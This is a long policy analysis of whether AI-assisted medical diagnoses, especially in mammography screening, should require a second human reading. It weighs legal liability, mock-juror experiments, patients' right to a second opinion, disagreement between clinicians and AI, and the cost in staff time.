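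The problem is less severe when the diagnosis came from a conversation, because there is no image in which the disease looks obvious afterwards. But a chatbot's saved answer could also make the right diagnosis look obvious in hindsight if it listed that diagnosis and the doctor chose another.

#### Why the doctor is the usual defendant

Most legal experts consider the clinician responsible when AI only assists, and contracts can reinforce this. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The American Medical Association is campaigning for new laws that would protect physicians who use AI as intended, and make hospitals, insurers or vendors responsible for errors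 if they required its use. It also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

The argument for moving liability away from doctors is that they often can't check what the software relied on. For example, an AI system might base a treatment recommendation on incomplete laboratory results. But moving too much liability would weaken doctors' reason to check at all. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are starting to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do, but that who is responsible varies from case to case. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

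Few real cases exist so far to settle who is liable. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. More will probably follow. By Berlin's figures, the first American lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, but the first over magnetic resonance imaging came after only four.

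### What mock jurors made of the disagreement

Because there are so few judgments to study, researchers have asked members of the public about hypothetical cases. Bettelheim (2026) reported on one such project for Axios in November, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In the main experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

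The table shows how many participants sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The brain bleed case had 652 participants and the cancer case had 682.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
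| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but more participants blamed them when the AI had found the disease. The increase was about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, blame fell only slightly, and the decreases in the second row could easily be chance.

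Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist more in the brain bleed case than in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher, thinks people often treat AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they know it makes mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

But the participants' leniency was not entirely logical. If half of the software's alarms are false, an alarm still means a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed. That is a strong reason to look again, as a good lawyer for the patient would point out. The 1% figure can also mislead. If only 2% of scans show a bleed, software that finds just half of them will be wrong in only about 1% of its all-clears. Courts that allow such figures would need an expert to explain them.

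#### Reading the scan twice

A second experiment is more relevant to the question of a second reading, but it involved only one radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. The 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, 2026).

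In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Almost 75% of participants found a breach of duty in the first version, compared with 53% in the second. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with AI. But the radiologist who read twice also formed an opinion without the AI, so participants may have valued the extra effort, the independent judgement or both. If they mainly valued the independence, two readings with the AI's marks visible would protect the doctor less.

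Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes practices longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. The study looked only at a case where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how people would judge a doctor who read twice and then made an error by following the AI.

#### Judges who rely on experts

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether doctors, who advise German courts, judge other doctors as American jurors do. They repeated an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the invented case, an AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's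 decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. American adults rated accepting it 5.45 on average and rejecting it 4.74, while German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they marked doctors down for rejecting standard advice about as much as the American public did.

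Court-appointed experts may therefore not remove the pressure to agree with AI. However, the experiment concerned treatment, and a doctor can look up a standard dose but has no such reference for interpreting a shadow on a scan. The German physicians also came from four academic hospitals, and few may have served as expert witnesses.

All of these studies used short written cases, without opposing lawyers or jury deliberation, either of which could change people's minds. In every case, the patient had already been harmed. Doctors who follow correct advice will harm fewer patients and face fewer lawsuits, so the percentages don't measure a doctor's total risk of losing a case.

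### Would a second reading protect the first doctor?

None of these experiments included a second clinician, so the answer depends on how their results extend to one. Suppose a colleague reads the scan and also sees nothing. The standard of care concerns what a competent colleague would have done, and this colleague read the scan the same way. That should help the first doctor, particularly with an expert who knows how difficult the scan was.

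But the AI's agreement hardly helped the radiologist's case with mock jurors, and a colleague's agreement might not help much either if jurors thought the second reading was a formality. The patient's lawyer would ask whether the second reader knew the first conclusion, had seen the same AI output, or had spent only ten seconds on the case. The doctor would have much better answers if the second reading was blinded and there was a record of when each clinician gave an opinion.

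#### More people to blame

The second clinician could become a defendant too, perhaps over a patient they had never met. This would spread the blame among doctors but might reduce the developer's share. In the Alabama case, a contract that left the decision to doctors was enough to protect the developer. If two doctors had approved the software's diagnosis, a developer could argue even more easily that the doctors were at fault. Legislators who want developers to remain responsible would have to write that into the rule.

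Second readers who fear a lawsuit may also order more tests. Bernstein warns about such defensive medicine, and Grayson Baird, who worked with him on both radiology studies, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI. If the London arbitrators had accepted every AI alarm to protect themselves, more than 2,000 healthy women would have had needless tests. The law would then have undone much of the benefit of human checks on the AI.

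#### A record of the warning

A second reading creates the most legal risk for the first doctor when the colleague disagrees, the service overrules the colleague, and the patient turns out to have the disease. The file then contains the colleague's warning, and possibly one from the AI. Jurors who blame a doctor for dismissing software might be even harsher when a colleague was dismissed. Blinding second readers to the first doctor's opinion would probably make such records more common, since blinded second readers in England agreed with recalls less often.

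Such a record can also mislead a court. For some of the London women whose cancer the arbitrators dismissed, the AI had marked the wrong place. A file that recorded only "AI: recall" would make the arbitrators look careless, but the marked image would help explain their decision. A rule should therefore require hospitals to keep the marks as well as the score.

Written reasons would also help. *Augmentation or erosion?* advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. The European Society of Breast Imaging, by contrast, lets radiologists overrule AI without giving a reason in the report. This saves time, but if the case goes to court years later, the radiologist may have only memory to explain the decision. A short note only for disagreements would be a sensible compromise, since readers agree about most cases.

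#### Skipping the second reading

A mandate would also change the standard of care. Today, an American radiologist who reads a mammogram alone follows normal practice. If the law required a second reader, a hospital that skipped one would have broken a safety rule, and a court could treat this as strong evidence, or even proof, of negligence.

The patient would still have to show that the omission caused the harm, which usually means showing that a second reader would probably have found the disease. That is difficult to show from average figures. In the Danish screening data, double reading corrected only 19% of the first reader's misses, and "probably" means more than 50%. A patient with an obvious tumour could overcome this with expert evidence, but if the tumour was subtle, the hospital could admit breaking the rule and still win. To enforce the duty, legislators would need fines or inspections,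 because they could not rely on lawsuits by injured patients.

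## Do patients have a right to a second opinion, and must it come from a doctor?

A lawsuit can compensate a patient only after a wrong diagnosis has done harm. To let patients protect themselves earlier, Ploug and Holm propose a right to an independent opinion on any diagnosis that AI helped to make. The health service would have to provide this opinion. Unlike a second-reading rule, the right would let the patient decide whether to get another opinion, and would allow another AI system to give it.

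### The argument, premise by premise

Ploug and Holm argue from five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect people less effectively than a right to a second opinion.
4. A second opinion is an effective way for people to protect themselves against some of this harm.
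5. There are no compelling reasons against such a right.

Few people would reject the first premise, but a right to protect yourself doesn't usually oblige anyone else to provide the means. Ploug and Holm acknowledge this gap and point out that informed consent has the same gap, yet most people accept it as a good way to respect patients' rights. The comparison is limited, because asking for consent takes a doctor a few minutes, while a second opinion may take another doctor a whole appointment.

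The premise that AI will cause harm is empirical and well supported. The software in the German screening study, for example, missed 13 of 115 cancers. Ploug and Holm also cite an American algorithm that helped choose patients for a programme of extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The premise would still be true of better AI, since even a system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors will harm someone.

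The claim about consent and refusal is partly empirical. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but loses its benefits, and its errors remain uncorrected for other patients. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers than double reading did, so refusing AI might have delayed some women's diagnoses. Ploug and Holm expect fewer patients to refuse as AI improves. They also cite evidence that people often consent out of habit, to get whatever depends on it. Refusal may protect patients even less if the law restricts it. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) supports a right to refuse AI, on grounds of autonomy and social pluralism, but would limit it in at least three circumstances.

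How well a second opinion protects patients depends on what happens when it conflicts with the first. Suppose an AI-assisted diagnosis of whether someone has a disease is correct 90% of the time, a second opinion is correct 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26% of patients. The first diagnosis will be correct for 18% of patients and the second for 8%, so a patient who always trusts the second opinion is more likely to give up a correct diagnosis than a wrong one. If a third opinion as accurate as the second settled the disagreements, accuracy would rise to about 93%. Unless the second opinion is clearly better than the first, the right to a second opinion should therefore include a way to settle disagreements.

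The last premise has the least support. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that second opinions would add to clinicians' work, but reply that AI could provide them at a reasonable price once many products compete. They leave open when an insurer or health service should have to pay, so it is unclear whether the cost is a compelling reason against the right.

### Why single out AI?

Doctors also make mistakes and show bias, so the same premises could justify a second opinion on any diagnosis. Ploug and Holm reply that AI is a special case, mainly because of how it reaches its conclusions. A doctor looks for the diagnosis that best explains the symptoms and can take the patient through the reasoning. Many AI systems weigh so many variables that nobody can explain to the patient how they reached their output.

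Doctors can't always explain themselves either. A radiologist who reads a mammogram in under a minute may recognise a tumour without being able to say how. Ploug and Holm think an appeal to experience still counts as a reason, for instance if the doctor has seen many patients with the same symptoms and all of them had the same disease. If so, an AI's track record should count too, and a doctor could tell a patient how many people with the same AI score turned out to be ill.

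Ploug and Holm's better argument is that explaining a diagnosis is a moral task, because the doctor must judge what each patient can understand, what makes them vulnerable and what they need to know to make a choice. They expected AI to outperform doctors in some fields long before it could explain diagnoses this way. Language models have since narrowed that gap. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients described using AI to make sense of their doctors' brief or technical explanations. However, a clear explanation may still misrepresent how a system reached its answer. In AI-assisted diagnosis, a clinician makes the final decision and can explain it, so their argument applies mainly to autonomous AI.

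Ploug and Holm would allow diagnoses that nobody can explain. If AI becomes much better than doctors, they think patients should have a right to be offered its diagnosis, even without human participation. Patients would have to be told about the system's use of data, possible biases and performance, and about how work is divided between the system and staff. A second-reading rule that covered autonomous AI would take away the option of a diagnosis without human participation.

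Ploug and Holm's other main reasons are automation bias and loss of skill. Experiments have since confirmed that wrong AI advice misleads many clinicians. Their evidence for loss of skill is much weaker. It comes from one study in which primary care doctors reported that electronic medical records had reduced their clinical knowledge, made them stereotype patients more and lowered their confidence. The Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant, though its results may reflect reduced attention. If doctors do lose skill, the patients they diagnose without AI will also need protection, as Ploug and Holm accept.

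They also point out that a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same data, so a patient gains nothing by asking it to reconsider. A doctor can reconsider, even one who used AI, so this argument too is about autonomous systems. Chatbots sometimes change their answers, but a different answer from the same model is hardly an independent opinion.

These reasons justify care with AI, but not limiting the right to a second opinion to cases where AI was used. Then a patient whose doctor worked alone could have less protection than one whose doctor used accurate software. A general right would avoid this. Germany's right to a second opinion before certain planned operations already applies whether or not the surgeon used AI.

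### Can another AI give the second opinion?

If most doctors come to depend on AI, patients may struggle to find one who can give an independent opinion. This is one reason Ploug and Holm would accept an opinion from another AI system. A second opinion from AI would also take less of clinicians' time.

Many people already consult AI about their health without any formal right to it. In a STAT opinion piece excerpted by Harvard Medical School, Raj Manrai and Adam Rodman cite a large survey in which more than half of American adults had entered their own health information into a language model. They also describe a mother whose son had chronic pain and had seen 17 physicians without a diagnosis. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord. Cases like this show that AI can find what doctors have missed, but not how often it does, because people are less likely to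 publicise its failures.

Ploug and Holm require the second system to be substantially independent of the first, but leave the definition of that independence to future research. Buying from a different company would not guarantee independence, since two companies may have trained their software on the same images or adapted the same underlying model. A health service could test for independence by running both systems on old cases with known outcomes and counting how often they miss the same patients. The more their errors overlap, the less the second system adds, as with two human readers.

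Patients tend to prefer a human check. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 91% wanted a radiologist to take a second look after a computer's diagnosis, and 79% wanted a computer's second opinion after a radiologist's. Only 15% would let AI decide alone, even if it was highly certain. But 52% would accept AI that outperformed radiologists, so for many patients the preference may depend on how accurate they think AI is.

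Some patients have a different objection. In interviews for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, one man said AI advice was only additional data, like readings from a heart monitor. He thought a second opinion had to come from another person who had looked at the same data. The researchers took this to mean that only a second doctor could bear the moral responsibility. Improving the software would not resolve this objection, but having a doctor take responsibility for the AI's second opinion might.

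Ploug and Holm suggest letting patients choose whether a doctor or an AI gives the second opinion, at least until there is better evidence. They think this evidence may eventually favour offering only the AI, in which case the right to a second opinion would not include the right to a human one.

### When the AI is the second opinion

Kempt and Nagel (2021) start from the opposite arrangement, in which the doctor diagnoses first and the AI gives the second opinion. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, they ask what the doctor should do if the AI disagrees.

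When two doctors disagree, they can compare their reasons. Each should treat the other as an equal and become less confident in their own diagnosis, and the doctor in charge needs a justification for dismissing the colleague's view. An AI can't take part in that discussion. Tools that show which features influenced its output can help, but according to Kempt and Nagel the doctor still has to interpret those features and supply the reasons. The doctor can't fully explain a diagnosis that relies on the AI, or show where the AI went wrong if they reject its output.

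Kempt and Nagel compare an AI that contradicts a doctor to a reliable colleague who is asked for an opinion, disagrees, and dies before the two can discuss the case. The doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer defend it or take responsibility for it. Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" therefore requires another doctor's opinion when the AI and the first doctor disagree, but not when they agree. They make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the duty to provide care outweighs these concerns.

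In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, about 53% of physicians surveyed said they would request a third opinion if they disagreed with an equally accurate AI. If the AI was more accurate than physicians, about 68% would request one, while 11% would favour the AI's answer.

The rule works only if doctors form their own opinion first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel worry that a doctor might see the AI's diagnosis first and then find reasons to support it. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. That may not be enough, since some clinicians in the study of hoarseness recorded a correct answer first and then switched to the AI's wrong one. If only the final answers counted, such cases would look like agreement and no second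 doctor would see them. The rule should therefore apply to the doctor's original answer.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justification too. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find out only by talking. A doctor can't ask an AI why it agreed. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if an unexplained disagreement requires another doctor, an unexplained agreement does too. Every case would then need a second doctor, and AI would save no time. They consider this a possible reason to reject the rule.

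A supporter of mandatory second opinions could accept the same reasoning and welcome its conclusion. But the reasoning leaves out that an error is much more likely when the doctor and the AI disagree. In the London study, very few of the cancers that screening originally found were in cases that neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged. Agreement can therefore be a good reason to use the second doctor's time elsewhere, even though it doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right.

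Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, test the rule on an invented 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Consulting another doctor could cause a dangerous delay, and that doctor might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor could learn from the disagreement and choose a compromise, such as a short course of treatment. They reject any standard procedure for all disagreements.

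The objection about delay applies to any emergency. The possibility of a third recommendation matters more when choosing a dose, because a doctor can compromise between two doses. It matters less for diagnosis, especially for a yes-or-no question such as whether to recall a woman after screening, where a third reader can only support one side or the other.

### Telling patients without offering an alternative

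*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, *Michigan Law Review*, 2026) proposes the more modest step of telling patients about AI without giving them any power over its use. It begins with a patient whose trusted doctor says a scan shows no tumour, and who learns weeks later that an algorithm had ruled out cancer.

American courts that follow *Canterbury v. Spence* expect doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important when deciding about care. Rodriguez argues that the use of AI can meet this test, because courts already treat as relevant the fact that another surgeon is taking over, a trainee is taking part or someone outside the hospital is reading a scan. Under this approach, doctors would have to tell patients when AI becomes a "meaningful participant" in diagnosis or treatment, but would not have to explain how the AI works, let the patient veto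 it or offer care without it. By contrast, Holm (2024) lists a right to "human only" care alongside the right to a second opinion.

It is hard to say when AI's role in a diagnosis becomes meaningful. If one radiologist reads a mammogram instead of two because of an AI risk score, the AI hasn't suggested a diagnosis, but the patient might well want to know that the score was used.

In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey of patients at one centre, 91% said doctors should tell them the AI's results, and about as many wanted an explanation if the radiologist disagreed with the AI. Cohen had earlier asked, in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, whether a doctor who overrules an AI without telling the patient violates the patient's right to informed consent.

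Telling patients about disagreements would probably lead many to ask for another opinion. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* describes an experiment in which participants judged radiologists more harshly for finding less than the AI did, but on average not for finding more. About one in 26 of the women whose AI alarms the London arbitrators overruled had cancer, a far higher share than among screened women in general. But if all of these women had known and requested another reading, most of the requests would have brought only worry and delay.

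In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025), Spector-Bagdady and London urge bioethicists to separate questions of autonomy from those of benefit and justice. Telling patients that a hospital uses poor software can inform them, but it doesn't make their diagnoses any safer. If patients had no right to a second opinion, the information would also help those who could pay for one much more than those who could not.

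### A right on request or a duty in every case

If a second opinion is a right rather than a requirement, patients can refuse it to avoid delay, extra appointments or another doctor seeing their private records. This choice matters most when the second doctor has to interview or examine the patient again. A second reading of a mammogram requires almost nothing from the woman, so autonomy is a much weaker objection to making it mandatory. A law requiring second opinions could also let patients decline them.

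The main weakness of a right to a second opinion is that few patients may use it. Only 1% to 3% of eligible patients used the voluntary American programmes for second opinions before surgery. If 200 of 10,000 AI-assisted diagnoses were wrong and a second clinician would correct a quarter of these errors, mandatory second opinions would correct 50. If instead only 3% of patients used a right to a second opinion, and their diagnoses were three times as likely to be wrong as the average, their 300 second opinions would correct four or five errors. Each opinion would be about three times as likely to correct an error as a mandatory one, but more than 90% of the errors that mandatory second opinions would correct would remain.

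The patients who benefited would probably also be better off than average, like those who already seek second opinions about cancer. In the survey about medical imaging, 95.2% of people of middle socioeconomic status wanted to know the AI's results, compared with 77.1% of those of low status. The difference suggests that disclosure alone wouldn't lead all groups to use the right equally, although wanting information isn't the same as using a right. Free second opinions and help with requesting them could reduce the gap. If second opinions were mandatory, patients wouldn't have to ask for them, but poorer areas might still have fewer or less experienced second readers.

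Many patients also don't know that AI contributed to their care. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) cites two surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, only 16% said a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought none had and 46% didn't know. In an American Medical Association survey, 72% of physicians said their practice used at least one of 17 kinds of AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a doctor may use AI for only some patients, but they suggest that many patients wouldn't know that a right to a second opinion on AI-assisted diagnosis applied to them.

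A right to a second opinion would therefore work better if patients were notified automatically. Every AI-assisted diagnosis could come with a notice like the one German surgeons must give before certain operations. The notice would help patients who already had doubts, but few women with an all-clear letter would be likely to act on it, and an unconscious patient could not.

If a second AI gave the opinion, hospitals would have less reason to wait for a patient to request it. They could run the AI on every scan within seconds, even in emergencies, and call a second doctor only when the two systems disagreed with each other or with the first doctor. Patients could keep the right to ask for a human opinion in the remaining cases. Ploug and Holm are willing to accept an AI second opinion, which weakens their case for making it optional, since a check that costs almost nothing could protect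 everyone by default.

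## What would the rule cost, and would a narrower one do better?

A second AI system can check a scan for almost nothing, but a second human reading takes a trained person's time, about a minute for an ordinary mammogram. The cost of a second-reading rule therefore depends on how many cases it covers, how long each one takes and whether anyone is free to do the work.

### Staff time for 100,000 screens

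Partridge, Darker and colleagues timed 48 readers at six NHS screening centres for *How long does it take to read a mammogram?* (2024). They divided the length of each reading session, excluding breaks, by the number of cases. Readers took 0.98 minutes on average for an ordinary digital mammogram and 2.09 for a tomosynthesis examination, which has many layers. Radiographers were about as fast as radiologists. At one site in the same trial, typical times fell to 0.68 minutes for mammograms and 1.17 for tomosynthesis after two years, according to *Learning curve of digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT) reading time* (2026).

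American radiologists seem to take longer. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* describes a study of 121,652 tomosynthesis examinations in which the average reading time fell from 2.8 to 2.2 minutes as radiologists worked through long batches.

The estimates in the table rest on these assumptions:

- Every case gets one complete second reading, which takes as long as the first.
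- A full-time reader spends 1,000 hours a year reading images, and meetings, teaching and other work take up the rest.
- In a country that already uses double reading, the rule doesn't change the time spent on arbitration.
- In a country with single reading, each reader flags 8.3% of women, the American average for tomosynthesis in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist DBT reading performance improves over time*. Half of the women one reader flags are also flagged by the other, so the two disagree about 8.3% of all women.
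- A third reader takes five minutes to settle each disagreement.

The 1,000 hours, the overlap between readers and the five minutes are guesses. The American reading time is the midpoint of the range above.

| | Double-reading country, ordinary mammograms | Double-reading country, tomosynthesis | Single-reading country, tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per second reading | 0.98 | 2.09 | 2.5 |
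| Hours of second reading | 1,630 | 3,480 | 4,170 |
| Extra hours to settle disagreements | 0 | 0 | 690 |
| Total hours | 1,630 | 3,480 | 4,860 |
| Full-time readers | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

A country where two people already read each mammogram already spends this time, so the rule would only stop it from saving hours with AI. If AI let a service drop 89% of its second readings, as in MASAI, the lost saving would be about 1,450 hours per 100,000 ordinary mammograms. A country where one person reads each mammogram would have to add all 4,860 hours.

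Second readings for the roughly 2.1 million women screened in the UK each year take the equivalent of about 34 full-time readers. American clinics perform about 43 million mammography procedures a year, according to the FDA's *MQSA National Statistics*, although this includes examinations of women with symptoms. If AI contributed to all of them, the rule would require the equivalent of about 2,090 full-time readers. That is 5.6% of the 37,482 radiologists that *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* counted for 2023, and only some of them read mammograms.

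Most other diagnoses take longer to check. If a CT scan takes 12 minutes to read, a second reading of 100,000 scans would take 20,000 hours, about 12 times as long as for ordinary mammograms. A second consultation of 20 minutes for each of 100,000 patients would take about 33,000 hours. Breast screening is therefore one of the areas where requiring a second clinician would take the least time, so it is a poor basis for estimating the time a general rule would require.

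### What Spain paid for each extra cancer

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) calculated the cost of a second reader in Barcelona. Two radiologists had independently read the digital mammograms of 28,636 women between 2009 and 2011. The researchers compared the actual spending and findings with what they would have been if the first radiologist had decided alone.

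| | Double reading | First reader alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 148 | 137 | 11 |
| Staff costs that depend on the reading method | €255,363 | €123,052 | €132,311 |
| Further tests | €205,170 | €154,570 | €50,600 |
| Total cost, including costs common to both | €1,318,968 | €1,135,445 | €183,523 |

Each extra cancer found by double reading cost €16,684, about twice the average cost of a cancer found by single reading (€8,287). Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective. But the average is a poor benchmark, because the hardest cancers to find will nearly always cost more than the rest. A health service needs to know whether finding one more cancer is worth €16,684.

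We can't tell from the study, because it didn't measure how much longer or better the women lived. Health economists often combine length and quality of life in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. Posso and colleagues cite a common limit of €30,000 per quality-adjusted year. By that standard, and leaving out the cost of treatment, finding an extra cancer would be worth the money if it gave the woman, on average, a little over half a quality-adjusted year. Six of the 11 extra cancers were in situ, so some women may have gained nothing. If only the five invasive cancers counted, each would have cost about €36,700 to find.

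Eleven cancers is also a very small number. By chance, a similar study could have found from about 6 to 20, which would put the price per cancer found between roughly €9,000 and €33,000. The radiologists were experienced, and Posso and colleagues caution that results could differ with less trained readers.

A second reader who works alongside AI would probably cost more per extra cancer found, because AI finds some of the same tumours. At the Spanish cost of about €6.40 per woman and the yields in the three European studies with AI, each extra cancer found would cost roughly €20,000 to €97,000. This estimate uses 2010 prices and assumes that further tests would cost the same per woman screened.

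The Spanish study also tested a narrower rule, which required double reading only for women attending for the first time. Double reading these women found just one more cancer than single reading did, for an extra €53,312, although the rule seems sensible because readers have no earlier mammogram for comparison. The other ten cancers that double reading added were in women who had been screened before. Anyone drafting a narrower rule should check where the second reader's extra diagnoses come from.

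### Who would do the readings?

More funding can't quickly increase the number of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the British shortage at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, and projects that it will reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Over the past five years, complex imaging has grown by 5.9% a year and the workforce that reads it by 3.9%. The college represents radiologists and bases the shortage on its own standard of safe care, so another body might calculate a smaller shortage. Reporting delays are easier to verify. In 2024/25, more than a million scans missed the 28-day reporting target.

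The 34 full-time readers who provide second readings in breast screening are very few compared with this shortage, and some are radiographers. A second reading of one million CT scans would require about 200 readers and increase the shortage by almost 9%.

AI has so far freed little time in British hospitals, though supporters of the rule might hope it will free enough for a second clinician to review each case. Nearly three-quarters of departments that use AI to help interpret images told the college that it had no effect on their workload. One radiologist said that AI slowed down reports on acute strokes because it was often wrong and the report then had to explain why.

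Other countries have more capacity for second readings than Britain, which has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with 12.7 across the EU and 15.8 in Denmark, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. Under a federal projection reported by the American College of Radiology (ACR), the United States will have enough radiologists to meet 90% of demand in 2038. The ACR expects the shortage to stay about the same if nobody acts. Rural areas may find it particularly hard to keep a second reader, since radiologists at practices with a rural site leave the profession 16% more often.

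### The dispute in New York

Some hospital managers want to cut costs by reducing human readings. On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, told a panel that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the regulations changed. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* reports that he wants AI to read scans first and radiologists to check only those it finds abnormal. Under his plan, most scans would go unread by any clinician.

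David Lubarsky, who runs a neighbouring hospital network, supported the idea. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI was wrong about 3 times in 10,000. In the American figures for tomosynthesis, radiologists found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 screens with a sensitivity of 87.4%, so they missed about 8 cancers per 10,000 screens. Lubarsky's figure is lower, but low-risk women have fewer cancers to miss, and software that flagged half of all women could easily achieve it. A fair comparison would need the same women, the same follow-up and the number of false alarms.

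Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital that serves many poor patients, said replacing radiologists with AI would be a "game-changer" for the hospital. Her case is harder to dismiss because her patients may otherwise wait for a reading or go without one.

Radiologists objected strongly, and Mohammed Suhail, in San Diego, told Radiology Business that letting AI read scans alone would "immediately result in patient harm and death". His claim goes beyond the evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, where AI alone flagged almost as many cancers as two radiologists, although people still decided which women to recall. But that study covered mammograms, so it gives little reassurance about the X-rays that Katz also mentioned.

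The president of the doctors' union in Katz's hospitals said the union welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' judgement without replacing it (Quee, 2026, *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*). Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School pointed out that aircraft can almost fly themselves yet still carry two pilots (Hall, 2026, *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*). His comparison supports a second human more than most of the other replies do. However, a second pilot protects everyone on board at once, while a second reader would have to read each scan separately.

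Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health services, questioned how much money replacing radiology staff would save. They account for less than 1% of the county service's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million. His argument also helps the case for second readings. If second readings added a tenth to the staff's work, the extra pay would be less than 0.1% of the budget. In a service like his, finding enough readers would be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

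### Delay, emergencies and hospitals with no second specialist

A little extra work can cause long delays in a department that is near capacity. Suppose its staff can read 1,000 scans a week and 940 arrive. If 5% need a second reading of equal length, the total is 987 readings, and the department keeps up. If 10% need one, the total is 1,034, and the backlog grows by 34 a week, reaching nearly two weeks' work after a year. If every scan needs one, the department needs almost twice as many staff.

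Such delays can do more harm than a second reader prevents. The Royal College of Radiologists cites evidence that in some settings each month's delay in cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. At that rate, a one-month delay for 1,000 patients with a 20% risk of dying would lead to about 20 more deaths. Four in five heads of British radiology departments already know of patients whose condition worsened because staff shortages caused a delay.

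A service can reduce this harm by acting on the first reading and changing course if the second reader disagrees. That works well when the first reader has found something, because the patient can start further tests at once. Patients whose first reading is clear could get a provisional result, but some would worry about it and others would forget it was provisional. The service would also need to make someone clearly responsible for contacting these patients if the second reader found disease.

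In an emergency, a later second reading mostly helps patients the hospital did not treat, such as someone sent home with a missed brain bleed. An emergency exemption could therefore require a second reading within hours for patients about to go home and allow more time for those kept under observation.

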